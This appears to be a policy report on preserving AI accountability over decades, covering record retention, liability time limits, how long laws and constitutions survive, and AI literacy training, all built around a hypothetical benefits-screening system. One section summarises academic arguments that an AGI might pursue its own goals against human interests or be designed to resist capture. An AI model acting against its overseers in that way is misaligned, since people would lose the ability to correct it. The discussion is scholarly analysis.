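A person harmed by a defective product can sue for compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive defines software as a product.

Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* describes two time limits on claims. Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market or into service, even if they knew none of this. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* adds that the ten-year limit extends to 25 years when medical evidence shows that the symptoms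 of an injury are slow to emerge.

A hospital might start using a newly launched AI system to plan radiotherapy in January 2029, after the AI Act's duties have begun to apply to medical devices. If the system set some doses too high, a patient treated that year could develop a second cancer in 2046. She could bring a claim until January 2054, provided she sued within three years of learning what had happened. But the duty to keep the technical documentation could have ended in January 2039, and the log of her treatment plan might have been deleted in 2029. For the last 15 years in which she could claim, the maker might lawfully have no evidence left for a court to order it to disclose.

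The product liability rules are clearer than Article 18 about changes. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the ten-year period for suing starts when the product "or the modified product" goes on the market. A substantial change can therefore give a claimant more time to sue, even if it doesn't extend anyone's duty to keep the evidence.

EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, discusses whether a ten-year limit is compatible with the right to an effective remedy for people whose injuries develop gradually, and whether the three-year period may start only once their condition has stabilised. The 25-year limit partly addresses the first question, but it is less useful to claimants if the records are kept for a much shorter time.

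The directive would not help the woman in the benefits case, because it covers death, personal injury and damage to property or data, and her loss is a smaller pension. If the rejection had made her ill, the illness might qualify, but the ordinary ten-year limit would have expired in 2038. Her best route is probably to ask the authority to correct its own decision under administrative law. Whether she can still do that in 2048 depends on national rules.

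### What American states require

The main American state laws on advanced AI require developers to publish information but impose only narrow duties to keep it. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. A developer may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive details, but must keep the removed information for five years.

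New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill for its final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same five-year rule. Both laws apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They define catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They might apply to the developer that rents its model to the benefits authority, but they would require it to keep almost no records about benefit decisions. Neither law's publication rules specify how long a report must stay online, and web pages often disappear.

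An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a more promising rule. It required developers to have an independent auditor check their safety procedures every year and to keep the auditor's summary report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced that version, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

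A record-keeping period tied to the product's lifetime suits long-lived systems better than a fixed one, but its length depends on whether the law counts the lifetime of a single model or of the whole system. If the benefits system's first model lasted 13 months, a period of its lifetime plus five years would end in February 2034. If the law counted the lifetime of the whole system, which is still running in 2048, the period would last until at least 2053.

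### Public-records law

Laws on government records usually base retention on a record's value instead of a product's launch date. Under the US Federal Records Act, a federal agency may destroy records only on a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. The schedules classify records as temporary or permanent, and agencies eventually transfer the permanent ones to the National Archives. Under the UK's Public Records Act 1958, government departments select records worth preserving and transfer them to the UK's National Archives within 20 years of creating them, unless they have permission to keep them longer. If a British department approved an AI system in January 2028 and selected the approval file for preservation, it would normally have to transfer the file by January 2048.

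Both laws date from the 1950s and define records broadly enough to include digital ones, so an AI log or a set of model instructions can qualify, but only if an official recognises its value. The approval file for a national benefits system is an obvious candidate for permanent preservation, unlike the logs of 300,000 individual claims a year. Papers held only by the supplier may also fall outside these laws unless the contract gives the government control over them. In an EU country, national archive law would play the same role for an authority and could require it to keep records for longer than the AI Act does.

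| Rule | Who it applies to, and what it covers | Period | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider's technical and quality documentation | 10 years from market or first use | Ends January 2038 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs that the provider or deployer controls | Appropriate to the purpose, at least 6 months | Could end in 2029 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public body's impact assessment | None stated | Depends on national law |
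| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer's unpublished details | 5 years | Model developer only, if at all |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agency's records | Set by approved schedule, sometimes permanent | Only if the authority were a US federal agency |
| UK Public Records Act | Government department's selected records | Transfer within 20 years, then permanent | If British, approval file moves by January 2048 |
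| Product Liability Directive | Injured person's right to claim | 3 years from awareness, within 10 years of market or first use (25 for slow-emerging injuries) | Does not cover a lost pension |

### How long would be long enough

Cost is the usual objection to longer retention periods, and storage is a small part of that cost. If storing a terabyte cost $100 a year, three copies of twenty years' logs, or 180 terabytes, would cost the authority $18,000 a year, about a third of a cent for each of six million claims. Even at ten times that price, the bill would be small for a national benefits office. Keeping the records readable and answering requests would cost more, because both need skilled staff. The burden would be heavier for a small supplier than for the authority, which is a reason to move the documents to a public archive early instead of making the supplier keep them longer.

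Data protection is a stronger objection. EU law generally forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, apart from the exception for public-interest archives. The rule limits the risk of theft, which grows the longer data is kept. If thieves had a 1% chance each year of breaking into the store, a medical record kept for six months would face a risk of about 0.5%, and one kept for twenty years about 18%. Every claimant would bear that risk, though few would ever need their logs.

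The Act's rules on testing for bias show how the two aims can conflict. The Omnibus lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias when no alternative would work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists timely deletion among the conditions. Under the original Act, the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people the data describes, but it prevents a later auditor from repeating the test. The authority should at least keep the method, the results and a record of who confirmed that the correction worked.

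Technical documentation contains few personal details, so privacy is a weak objection to keeping it. There seems to be little reason to allow anyone to delete it while the system is still in use. A better rule would require someone to keep the documentation of every version until the system is no longer in use and the time limit for every possible legal claim has passed.

Logs require more compromise. One option is to keep only a random sample after the first few years. A 1% sample of the benefits system's claims would contain 3,000 a year. Suppose half came from each of two groups, and the system recommended rejecting 25% of one group and 20% of the other. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand samples, so an auditor would have good evidence that the system treated the groups differently, but would not yet know why. Keeping only a sample would expose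 far fewer people to data theft, but the woman's file would have only a 1% chance of being in it.

The law could protect her as well by basing how long each log is kept on the entitlement it affects. The authority already needs her contribution record until she draws her pension, so it could keep the 2029 recommendation and the evidence behind it for the same time, under restricted access. It could keep logs of claims it paid in full for a much shorter time, except those in the sample.

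The authority could do most of this without new legislation. The ten-year retention period in Article 18 is a minimum, and regular deposits under the authority's 2028 contract would give it a copy of the documentation before the company closed in 2035.

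## Making rules last without tying the hands of later generations

A duty to keep the log of the 2029 rejection helps the woman only if the duty still exists when she asks for the log. Her country might hold four or five general elections before 2048, and each new parliament could repeal the duty. Lawmakers in 2028 could try to prevent that by making it hard to change, but they would then be deciding for people who are too young to vote or not yet born, about a technology whose future nobody can predict.

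### How long different instruments last

A company's promise is the easiest protection to obtain, but it is also the easiest to lose because the company can usually withdraw it. For example, a developer that promises to preserve its old models can change that policy whenever it likes, unless a customer has put the promise into a contract.

A government can adopt an executive order or directive quickly, and its successor can cancel it just as quickly. *Between Niti and Nyaya* gives an American example. In December 2020 the federal government began requiring its agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to tell people when they had used AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeals and human oversight, but dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out, which had lasted about a year.

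The paper contrasts executive remedies, which can be revoked, with statutes, which are slow to pass but durable. This contrast rests on a handful of cases, and some others fit it less well. The lists of AI uses survived a change of president, but Congress had also required them by statute in December 2022. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. The EU amended its AI Act within two years of its entry into force.

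A rule can also last without being much use to the people it concerns. The paper's main study covers North Carolina, where agencies "shall provide notice" to people their AI may affect, under an official framework that expressly creates no enforceable right. A benefits claimant can still use the ordinary appeal, but has no AI-specific right to learn that software was involved or to challenge its part in the decision. The paper warns that lists and published plans may win public trust before anyone can use them to correct a mistake, though it has not shown that this happens.

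Treaties can last for generations, partly because leaving one damages a country's relations with others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But most treaties let a country leave after giving notice. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025.

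Constitutions are often short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitution of an independent state since 1789, leaving out the United Kingdom. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and they estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. In an average country, a right written into a new constitution in 2028 would have roughly even odds of still being in force under that constitution in 2048.

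A constitution's chances of lasting depend heavily on the country. Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, calculated in 2025 that constitutions had lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, compared with 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first average falls to about 40 without the British constitution, which Jones dates from 1689. Jones found fewer new constitutions in both regions since 1945. Elkins and colleagues had found that newer constitutions were more fragile, but their data covered the whole world, including many young states in Africa and Asia.

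| Instrument | Who can end it | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company or its buyer | Rarely longer than the company |
| Executive order or directive | The current government | The American duty to give notice lasted about a year |
| Statute | Usually an ordinary majority in parliament | Two years for Colorado's AI law, nearly seventy so far for the UK's Public Records Act |
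| Treaty | Each country for itself, usually after notice | The Non-Proliferation Treaty has applied since 1970, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Constitutional provision | A special majority, or whoever replaces the constitution | The average constitution lasts 17 years |

The constitutional figure counts only replacements of whole documents. A provision can disappear earlier through an amendment or reappear in the next constitution. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so a good deal of the old one usually carries over.

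### Why rigid rules can break sooner

Lawmakers entrench a rule by requiring more than an ordinary vote to repeal it, such as a two-thirds majority, votes in two successive parliaments or a referendum. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how easy it was to change, and found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

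Their explanation is that a leader who wants something the constitution forbids can give up, amend it or replace it, and is more likely to replace it when amendment is very difficult. Hugo Chávez could not get changes through Venezuela's legislature, and oversaw a new constitution in 1999. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay in office longer got their constitutions amended, and those constitutions survived.

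This is a correlation across countries with very different histories, so other differences between them may explain part of it. It also concerns the survival of the whole document, while the woman needs a particular right within it to survive. The amendments in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia removed limits on the president's time in office, and a government could remove a claimant's right to an explanation in the same way.

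Entrenched technical detail can become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A 2028 clause on preserving model weights might protect nothing in 2048 if AI systems work differently by then. It therefore seems wise to entrench very little: a right to an explanation, a duty to keep the evidence for as long as a decision still affects someone, and a court's power to obtain it. Legislatures can define in ordinary law which files count as evidence.

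### Budgets, reviews and expiry dates

An office can keep its legal powers but lose the money to use them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes giving institutions that work on prevention constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. Sahoo argues that each visible crisis takes money and staff from slower problems, until nobody is left to do the long-term work. In Sahoo's simulation, it takes 15 to 20 years for people's capacity to govern to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt only the usual safeguards. Those figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not measure any real institution.

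Sahoo accepts that protected budgets would sometimes waste money. Inflation can also erode their value unnoticed. If a constitution guaranteed an AI audit office €10 million a year and prices rose by 3% annually, the money would buy only about 55% as much after twenty years. Linking the budget to wages would largely solve this.

A government could instead set up an endowment. Norway's sovereign wealth fund covers about 20% of the national budget, according to Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, the audit office would need an endowment of about €333 million to produce €10 million a year. A later finance minister might well prefer to spend that endowment on something else.

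A review clause requires somebody to review a law on set dates. Article 112 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year, at least at first, whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, so it should have completed five evaluations by 2048. But the Commission itself judges whether amendments are necessary, and even if it reports serious problems, the Act stays the same until the Parliament and the Council amend it. They can also amend the Act before a scheduled evaluation, as the Digital Omnibus showed.

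The reviews would be more useful if national authorities also had to sample decisions made five years earlier and report how many they could still explain.

A sunset clause ends a law unless lawmakers renew it. It can fail when lawmakers make a temporary power permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A law can also lapse because its supporters cannot win a majority in time, as the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did in 2004.

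An expiry date suits the permission to use an AI system better than it suits the rights of the people affected. Suppose parliament had to renew the woman's right to an explanation every five years, with a 90% chance each time. The right would have a 66% chance of surviving four renewals. If the authority's permission to use the system expired every five years instead, the system would stop if parliament did nothing, and she would keep her right. The authority would need a realistic plan for processing claims without the system, or parliament would feel forced to renew the permission every time.

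### Offices for future generations

Future generations cannot vote or lobby, so some countries have created an office to speak for them. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it. Shoham could request information from public bodies, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice could delay legislation. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it abolished the office in 2010. Critics in the Knesset objected to the office's cost and to how much it interfered with their work.

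Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007, mainly to protect the right to a healthy environment. The first commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints, comment on draft laws and call for harmful activities to stop. In January 2012, a new constitution merged the specialist ombudsmen into one office, and the commissioner became a deputy with less independent power. Because this was part of a wider reorganisation, it is hard to say whether the office's work contributed to its demotion. Yusuf and colleagues still list it under its 2007 title and don't mention the merger.

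The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. Public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but may decline to follow them if they have a good reason. The best-known test of the Act was a planned motorway near Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed. Wales's First Minister cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and environmental impact, although a planning inspector had supported it. Howe may have influenced that decision, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop the project.

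The Israeli and Hungarian offices could obstruct other institutions, and both lost their independence within ten years. The Welsh commissioner mostly advises, and the office still exists after more than a decade. These cases suggest that a guardian with strong powers needs allies in parliament as well as a good statute, though three cases cannot establish a rule. For AI, a narrow power to demand evidence might provoke less resistance than a power to delay laws.

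International efforts have so far produced declarations and proposals with little force. On 22 September 2024 the UN's 193 member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, together with a Global Digital Compact that covers AI. The declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody a right to bring a complaint. It provides for a review by the General Assembly in the session that begins in September 2028.

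Yusuf and colleagues, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed in 2025 that nobody had yet tried to connect the two documents. They propose a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would share scenarios and early warnings. They also propose an Earth Stewardship Initiative, which would turn the UN's Trusteeship Council into a forum for global commons and public goods, including AI. Either proposal might help governments notice a problem earlier, but neither would oblige a company to hand over a log.

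Entrenchment can also preserve an institution after its work is done, as it has with the Trusteeship Council. The UN created the council to supervise territories on their way to self-government, and it suspended its work in 1994 after the last of them, Palau, became independent. The council still formally exists because removing it from the UN Charter would require two-thirds of the member states to ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

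The Future Generations Initiative has called for an EU commissioner with legislative powers who could step in when a decision compromises future generations. The European Commission that took office in December 2024 has a weaker version of this role. Commissioner Glenn Micallef is responsible for intergenerational fairness along with youth, culture and sport, and the Commission's president asked him to develop a strategy on intergenerational fairness. A Commission normally serves five years, and the next president could drop the portfolio without repealing any law.

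### Should the dead rule the living?

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the living hold the earth in usufruct, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces until they die. He reasoned that a generation can have no greater rights than its members. He used life expectancy figures to estimate that most of the adults alive at any given moment would be dead after about 19 years, so the majority that had consented to a law would no longer exist.

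Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it for longer would be "an act of force" (*Jefferson and Madison Letters*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2025). He did not think a new generation's power to repeal a law was equivalent to having the law expire, because factions, corruption and awkward procedures can stop a majority from getting its way.

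Under Jefferson's rule, a right to an explanation that parliament created in 2029 would expire in 2048, just as the woman needed it.

Madison answered in February 1790 that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they are entitled to it only in its natural state. The Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes him as saying that "the improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. He added that some debts, such as those from a war of defence, may mainly benefit later generations. He also thought that if laws expired regularly, there would be gaps in government, property would become insecure as each deadline approached, and the law would lose the respect that comes with age. In his view, people who could repeal a law but leave it alone have tacitly consented to it.

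Some evidence supports Madison. Elkins and colleagues found that long-lived constitutions and stable democracy tend to occur together, and that France is one of the few stable democracies to have replaced its constitution periodically. They could not show that one causes the other, and they noted that Jefferson would have had little objection to constitutions lasting 17 years on average.

Madison's argument justifies some of the benefits system's inherited rules better than others. People in 2048 benefit from a pension system that earlier generations built and paid for, so it seems fair that they also honour its old promises, including correcting the woman's record. They have no comparable duty to keep a screening rule that was a mistake from the start. Tacit consent also requires people to know what they are consenting to, so they have not accepted a rule merely by leaving it in software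 that nobody has examined since 2031.

### When the law is written into software

*Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (Almada, 2023) explains how rules get buried in software. Lawmakers set a general requirement and oblige software designers to build it into their systems. The designers have to decide what the requirement means in practice, so they become unelected rule-makers. The software then applies their interpretation to everyone until somebody changes it.

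Almada argues that although a constitution entrenches a text, later judges can reinterpret it, whereas software entrenches one reading. Suppose benefit law requires "recent" medical evidence, and in 2028 the company's engineers set the limit at 90 days. In 2036, with the law's wording unchanged, a court rules that a report from the previous year can still count as recent. A human caseworker could apply the new meaning the next morning, but the software would go on marking down 100-day-old reports.

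Replacing the system may not remove the old reading, because designers often need a new system to behave like its predecessor. The authority might approve each new model by running it on 1,000 test claims with known correct answers. If those answers still treat a 100-day-old report as too old, the authority will keep choosing models that follow the engineers' 2028 rule long after it has replaced the original code.

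Almada does not conclude that lawmakers should stop regulating software in this way, because small systems are easier to change and stability is sometimes welcome. Designers could build systems in separate modules, so that changing one rule does not affect the others, and keep automatic logs to help people trace the source of a bad outcome. Regulators could order the recall of software that nobody can repair, and organise pools of people who still understand old technology.

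This is a legal argument with examples, and Almada says people still need ways to measure entrenchment. One simple measure would be the number of days between a court ruling and the first decision that complies with it. The delay might be shorter for a language model than for an old COBOL program, because the model's instructions can be in ordinary English. But a preference the model acquired in training does not appear in those instructions, so the authority might not know there was anything to change.

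### Leaving reasons as well as conclusions

If the authority in 2028 leaves its successors only a conclusion, such as the 90-day limit, an official in 2048 can only keep it or guess that it is out of date. The authority could also leave the reason for the limit (in a trial, older reports had led to overpayments), the objections to it (two caseworkers warned that people in rural areas wait four months to see a specialist) and a procedure for changing it. The official could then check whether older reports still lead to overpayments and whether rural patients still wait four months.

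Courts have long preserved dissents by publishing them with their judgments, where later lawyers can find them. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. In 1954 it ruled against segregation in schools. Much else had changed by then, so Harlan's dissent was probably a small part of the cause. But anyone reading the 1896 case could see that the court had heard the opposing argument and rejected it.

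Keeping a record of why people did something answers much of Jefferson's objection, because the record doesn't oblige anyone to go on doing it. People in 2048 can delete an archive they consider useless, but they can't recreate one that their predecessors deleted in 2030. If the aim is to leave later generations free, keeping too much is therefore a safer mistake than keeping too little, at least where privacy allows it.

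The archive does not answer the whole objection. Someone has to pay for it every year, which is the kind of charge on the living that Madison defended. Official reasons can be as flattering as official summaries, so the dissents may be more valuable. Jefferson's doubts about repeal also still apply. A parliament may be legally free to abolish the 90-day limit but unable to do so in practice if nobody can change the software without stopping payments.

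The authority should therefore test whether it can still change the rules, as well as testing the records. Once a year it could change one rule in a copy of the system and see how long the change takes, what else breaks, and whether its own staff can do the work without the supplier.

Some rules still have to bind later governments. If the parliament of 2028 lets its successors delete the AI system's logs, a government in 2035 can destroy the evidence that people in 2048 would need to reconsider the system. A duty to keep the logs slightly restricts the 2035 government but leaves the people after it with more choice. Jefferson might have accepted this duty more readily than a fixed rule about medical evidence, though he would probably have wanted the duty to expire too.

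### Advanced AI as a project between generations

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, applies the idea of continuity between generations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every respect. Researchers often aim for "intent alignment", in which a system tries to do what its operators want. Friederich argues that achieving this for AGI would create another danger, because the operators would have enormous power. Benevolent operators might use the system well, but they can change their minds, and others will eventually succeed them.

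Friederich argues that the risk of an AGI pursuing its own goals against human interests is greatest during the transition to AGI and should fall once developers learn how to prevent it, but that the risk of somebody misusing an obedient AGI lasts as long as the AGI exists. Rules about who may use the AGI would help only partly, because an obedient system would still obey a leader who broke them.

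Friederich's alternative is to develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project". The systems would be a permanent part of society, respect human rights, and resist capture by any individual. Friederich compares them to universities, whose norms of academic freedom protect them from powerful people, and to energy systems, which can serve everyone under public or private ownership. They would also resemble a constitution and the institutions that uphold it, which creates a trade-off over how rigid they should be. Letting societies that violate human rights join on their own terms would weaken the systems' protection of those rights, but refusing might lead those societies to build a hostile AGI of their own.

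The proposal fits poorly with later generations' power to revise the rules. A system that resists takeover has to tell a coup from a lawful reform, so its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as one. If they got this wrong, later generations would face an extreme form of Almada's problem, because the software would actively defend an outdated reading of the constitution. Friederich presents the idea tentatively, admits that its steps are "grossly underspecified", and warns that it may be impossible to change AGI's basic character once copies have spread. That is a strong reason to settle in advance how people could correct AGI.

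### Does the long term distract from the present?

The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch thinks speculation about the distant future already takes too much attention from people whom AI harms today. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They object that longtermists treat superintelligent AI as inevitable, when people could still choose whether and how to build it. They also object to calculations that multiply a guessed probability by a huge number of future people. If a project had a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, it would count as saving ten billion, which would outweigh any improvement to a benefits office.

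Loi and colleagues also argue that such calculations look neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify. The approach attracts a lot of money, including $336 million for AI safety research from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It also suits technology companies, because they can fund research on extinction while avoiding responsibility for harm their products already cause. AlgorithmWatch prefers to work on rights assessments, investigations of discrimination and working conditions, and the balance of power between companies, governments and the public.

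Loi and colleagues accept that work on near-term accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when one side treats extinction as categorically more important. They also want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", which is close to the aim of accountability across generations.

An appeals officer in 2029 would need the same log from the benefits system that a court would need in 2048. If 5% of claimants appealed, good logs would benefit 15,000 people a year almost immediately, so the case for keeping the records does not depend on trillions of future people. A right to obtain evidence, an independent auditor and a working way to correct mistakes would also help people now and later.

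The two aims still sometimes compete for money. A sealed copy of the model's weights would mostly help people in the 2040s, while more appeals staff would help people waiting for a decision this month. An authority with a long queue of appeals should usually hire the staff first, unless it would lose the chance to obtain something it needs to preserve. If the developer is about to withdraw the 2028 model, the authority should secure the copy first, because it may never get another chance and can hire another appeals officer next year.

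## Teaching people to understand, question and judge AI systems

A 35-year-old engineer who examines the woman's claim in 2048 would have been 15 when the authority launched the benefits system in 2028. Many of the caseworkers and lawyers involved will be no older. The people using any archives and laws that survive from 2028 will have learned about AI later, probably from teachers who never worked with the archived model.

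Proposals for AI education often combine three aims that need separate programmes.

| Aim | Who learns | What they should be able to do afterwards | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | School pupils, the public, staff who use AI | Recognise that software may have influenced a decision, doubt its output and know whom to ask | Standard tests of large samples |
| Professional training | Auditors, engineers, caseworkers, court experts | Find a system's errors and reconstruct an old decision | Planted errors, and old cases with known answers |
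| Ethical judgement | Officials who approve, run or review a system | See whose interests conflict, give reasons, and say what would change their minds | Blind marking of written judgements on unfamiliar cases |

General literacy might lead the woman to suspect that software screened her claim, but it would not teach her to read the log. An engineer who can read the log may not have thought carefully about whether a 5% error rate is acceptable. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* makes the related argument that AI literacy, as usually taught, helps people operate within existing systems but does not enable them to question or redirect those systems.

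### The EU's duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement from the Commission and national governments. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), recommended keeping the duty on organisations that develop and use AI, and said that any new task for governments should be in addition to it. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) warned that encouragement alone could weaken governance if organisations stopped prioritising competence.

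The final amendment is a compromise. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. The Commission and national governments must support employers' efforts, and the Commission must also publish examples of how to comply.

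The European Parliament and Council justified the change mainly by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and by citing data showing that it made compliance more burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The argument about small companies is reasonable, but it does not apply to a national benefits office.

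EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objected that the new wording may make the duty less direct and harder to enforce. It warned that weaker literacy could leave staff less able to challenge AI outputs in areas such as welfare. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the learning platform KI-Campus, welcomed the amendment as pragmatic because training remains compulsory.

The legal change is smaller than the dispute suggests. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4* points out, the original duty required organisations to act only to their "best extent", so one caseworker's ignorance would not have proved a breach. But a supervisor could ask whether staff knew enough. Now the supervisor would mainly ask what the employer did, and an authority that showed all its staff an hour-long video might argue that it had complied.

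For the benefits system, Article 26 of the Act is probably more useful. From December 2027 it will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the benefits authority to keep its training materials or test results. Without these records, a court in 2048 could not tell whether the caseworker who signed the 2029 rejection had learned how the system could go wrong.

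### AI literacy in schools

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. They had released a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries (OECD and European Commission, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, 2026).

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists the framework's four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each domain contains several competences, with classroom examples. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*, ethical matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability run through the whole framework instead of forming a separate topic. That could help pupils connect ethics to real uses of AI, though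 busy teachers may find ethics easier to skip when it isn't a separate topic.

No country has to adopt the framework. In *We finally have a definition · it's still half the problem*, Singh (2026) considers it the most coherent curriculum structure of its kind but notes that it provides no qualifications and no money for training teachers.

The first large test will come in 2029, when PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy for the first time, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The pupils who take it will be about 34 in 2048. PISA tests a new sample of pupils each time, so later rounds could show whether 15-year-olds are improving, but not what the pupils tested in 2029 remember as adults.

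### Why specialists need real cases

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that experience gives radiologists considerable but incomplete protection against bad advice from a machine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but still only 46% when it was wrong.

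A test of caseworkers therefore has to include wrong recommendations. Suppose the benefits system gives a wrong recommendation on 5% of claims. A caseworker who signs everything unread will still be right 95% of the time. If the authority plants 20 wrong recommendations among 100 test claims, the same caseworker will catch none of them. The authority should also count how often staff reject correct recommendations, because otherwise staff could pass by rejecting everything.

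Auditors need to be able to spot errors and also to work with old cases whose records are incomplete or inconsistent. An attachment may be missing, two logs may use different clocks, and a retired official's memory may contradict the file. A manual can warn about these problems, but much of the skill of handling them is tacit, like the knowledge weapons designers gained by working with experienced colleagues. A trainee auditor might spend six months watching investigations, then reopen closed cases whose answers the supervisor knows, before leading a live one.

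This takes planning, because an office that starts training a successor only when an expert resigns will usually be too late. Suppose an audit office has three AI specialists who each stay eight years, and a successor needs two years of training. Over twenty years the office will replace 7.5 specialists on average, which will take 15 person-years of training. It should therefore expect to have a trainee about three-quarters of the time.

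### What the nuclear industry does about retirements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes safe and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, launched a programme on nuclear knowledge management in 2002. Many countries had stopped building reactors, their experienced staff were approaching retirement, and few young people were choosing nuclear careers. Existing plants still needed people to run and eventually dismantle them.

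*Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (IAEA, 2006) describes one of the programme's most practical tools, which came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company in the United States. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they are likely to leave, and from 1 to 5 on how hard their knowledge would be to replace. They multiply the two scores, and a result of 20 or more calls for immediate action.

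At the benefits authority, an engineer who will retire within a year and is the only person who understands the model's fraud instructions would score 5 × 5, or 25. A caseworker retiring on the same day from a job that 200 others can do would score 5 × 1, or 5. Before the engineer leaves, the authority could record interviews with them, hire a successor early so that the two can work together, or simplify the instructions so that nobody needs the engineer's knowledge.

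Licensed nuclear reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. No comparable licence exists for people who oversee AI systems.

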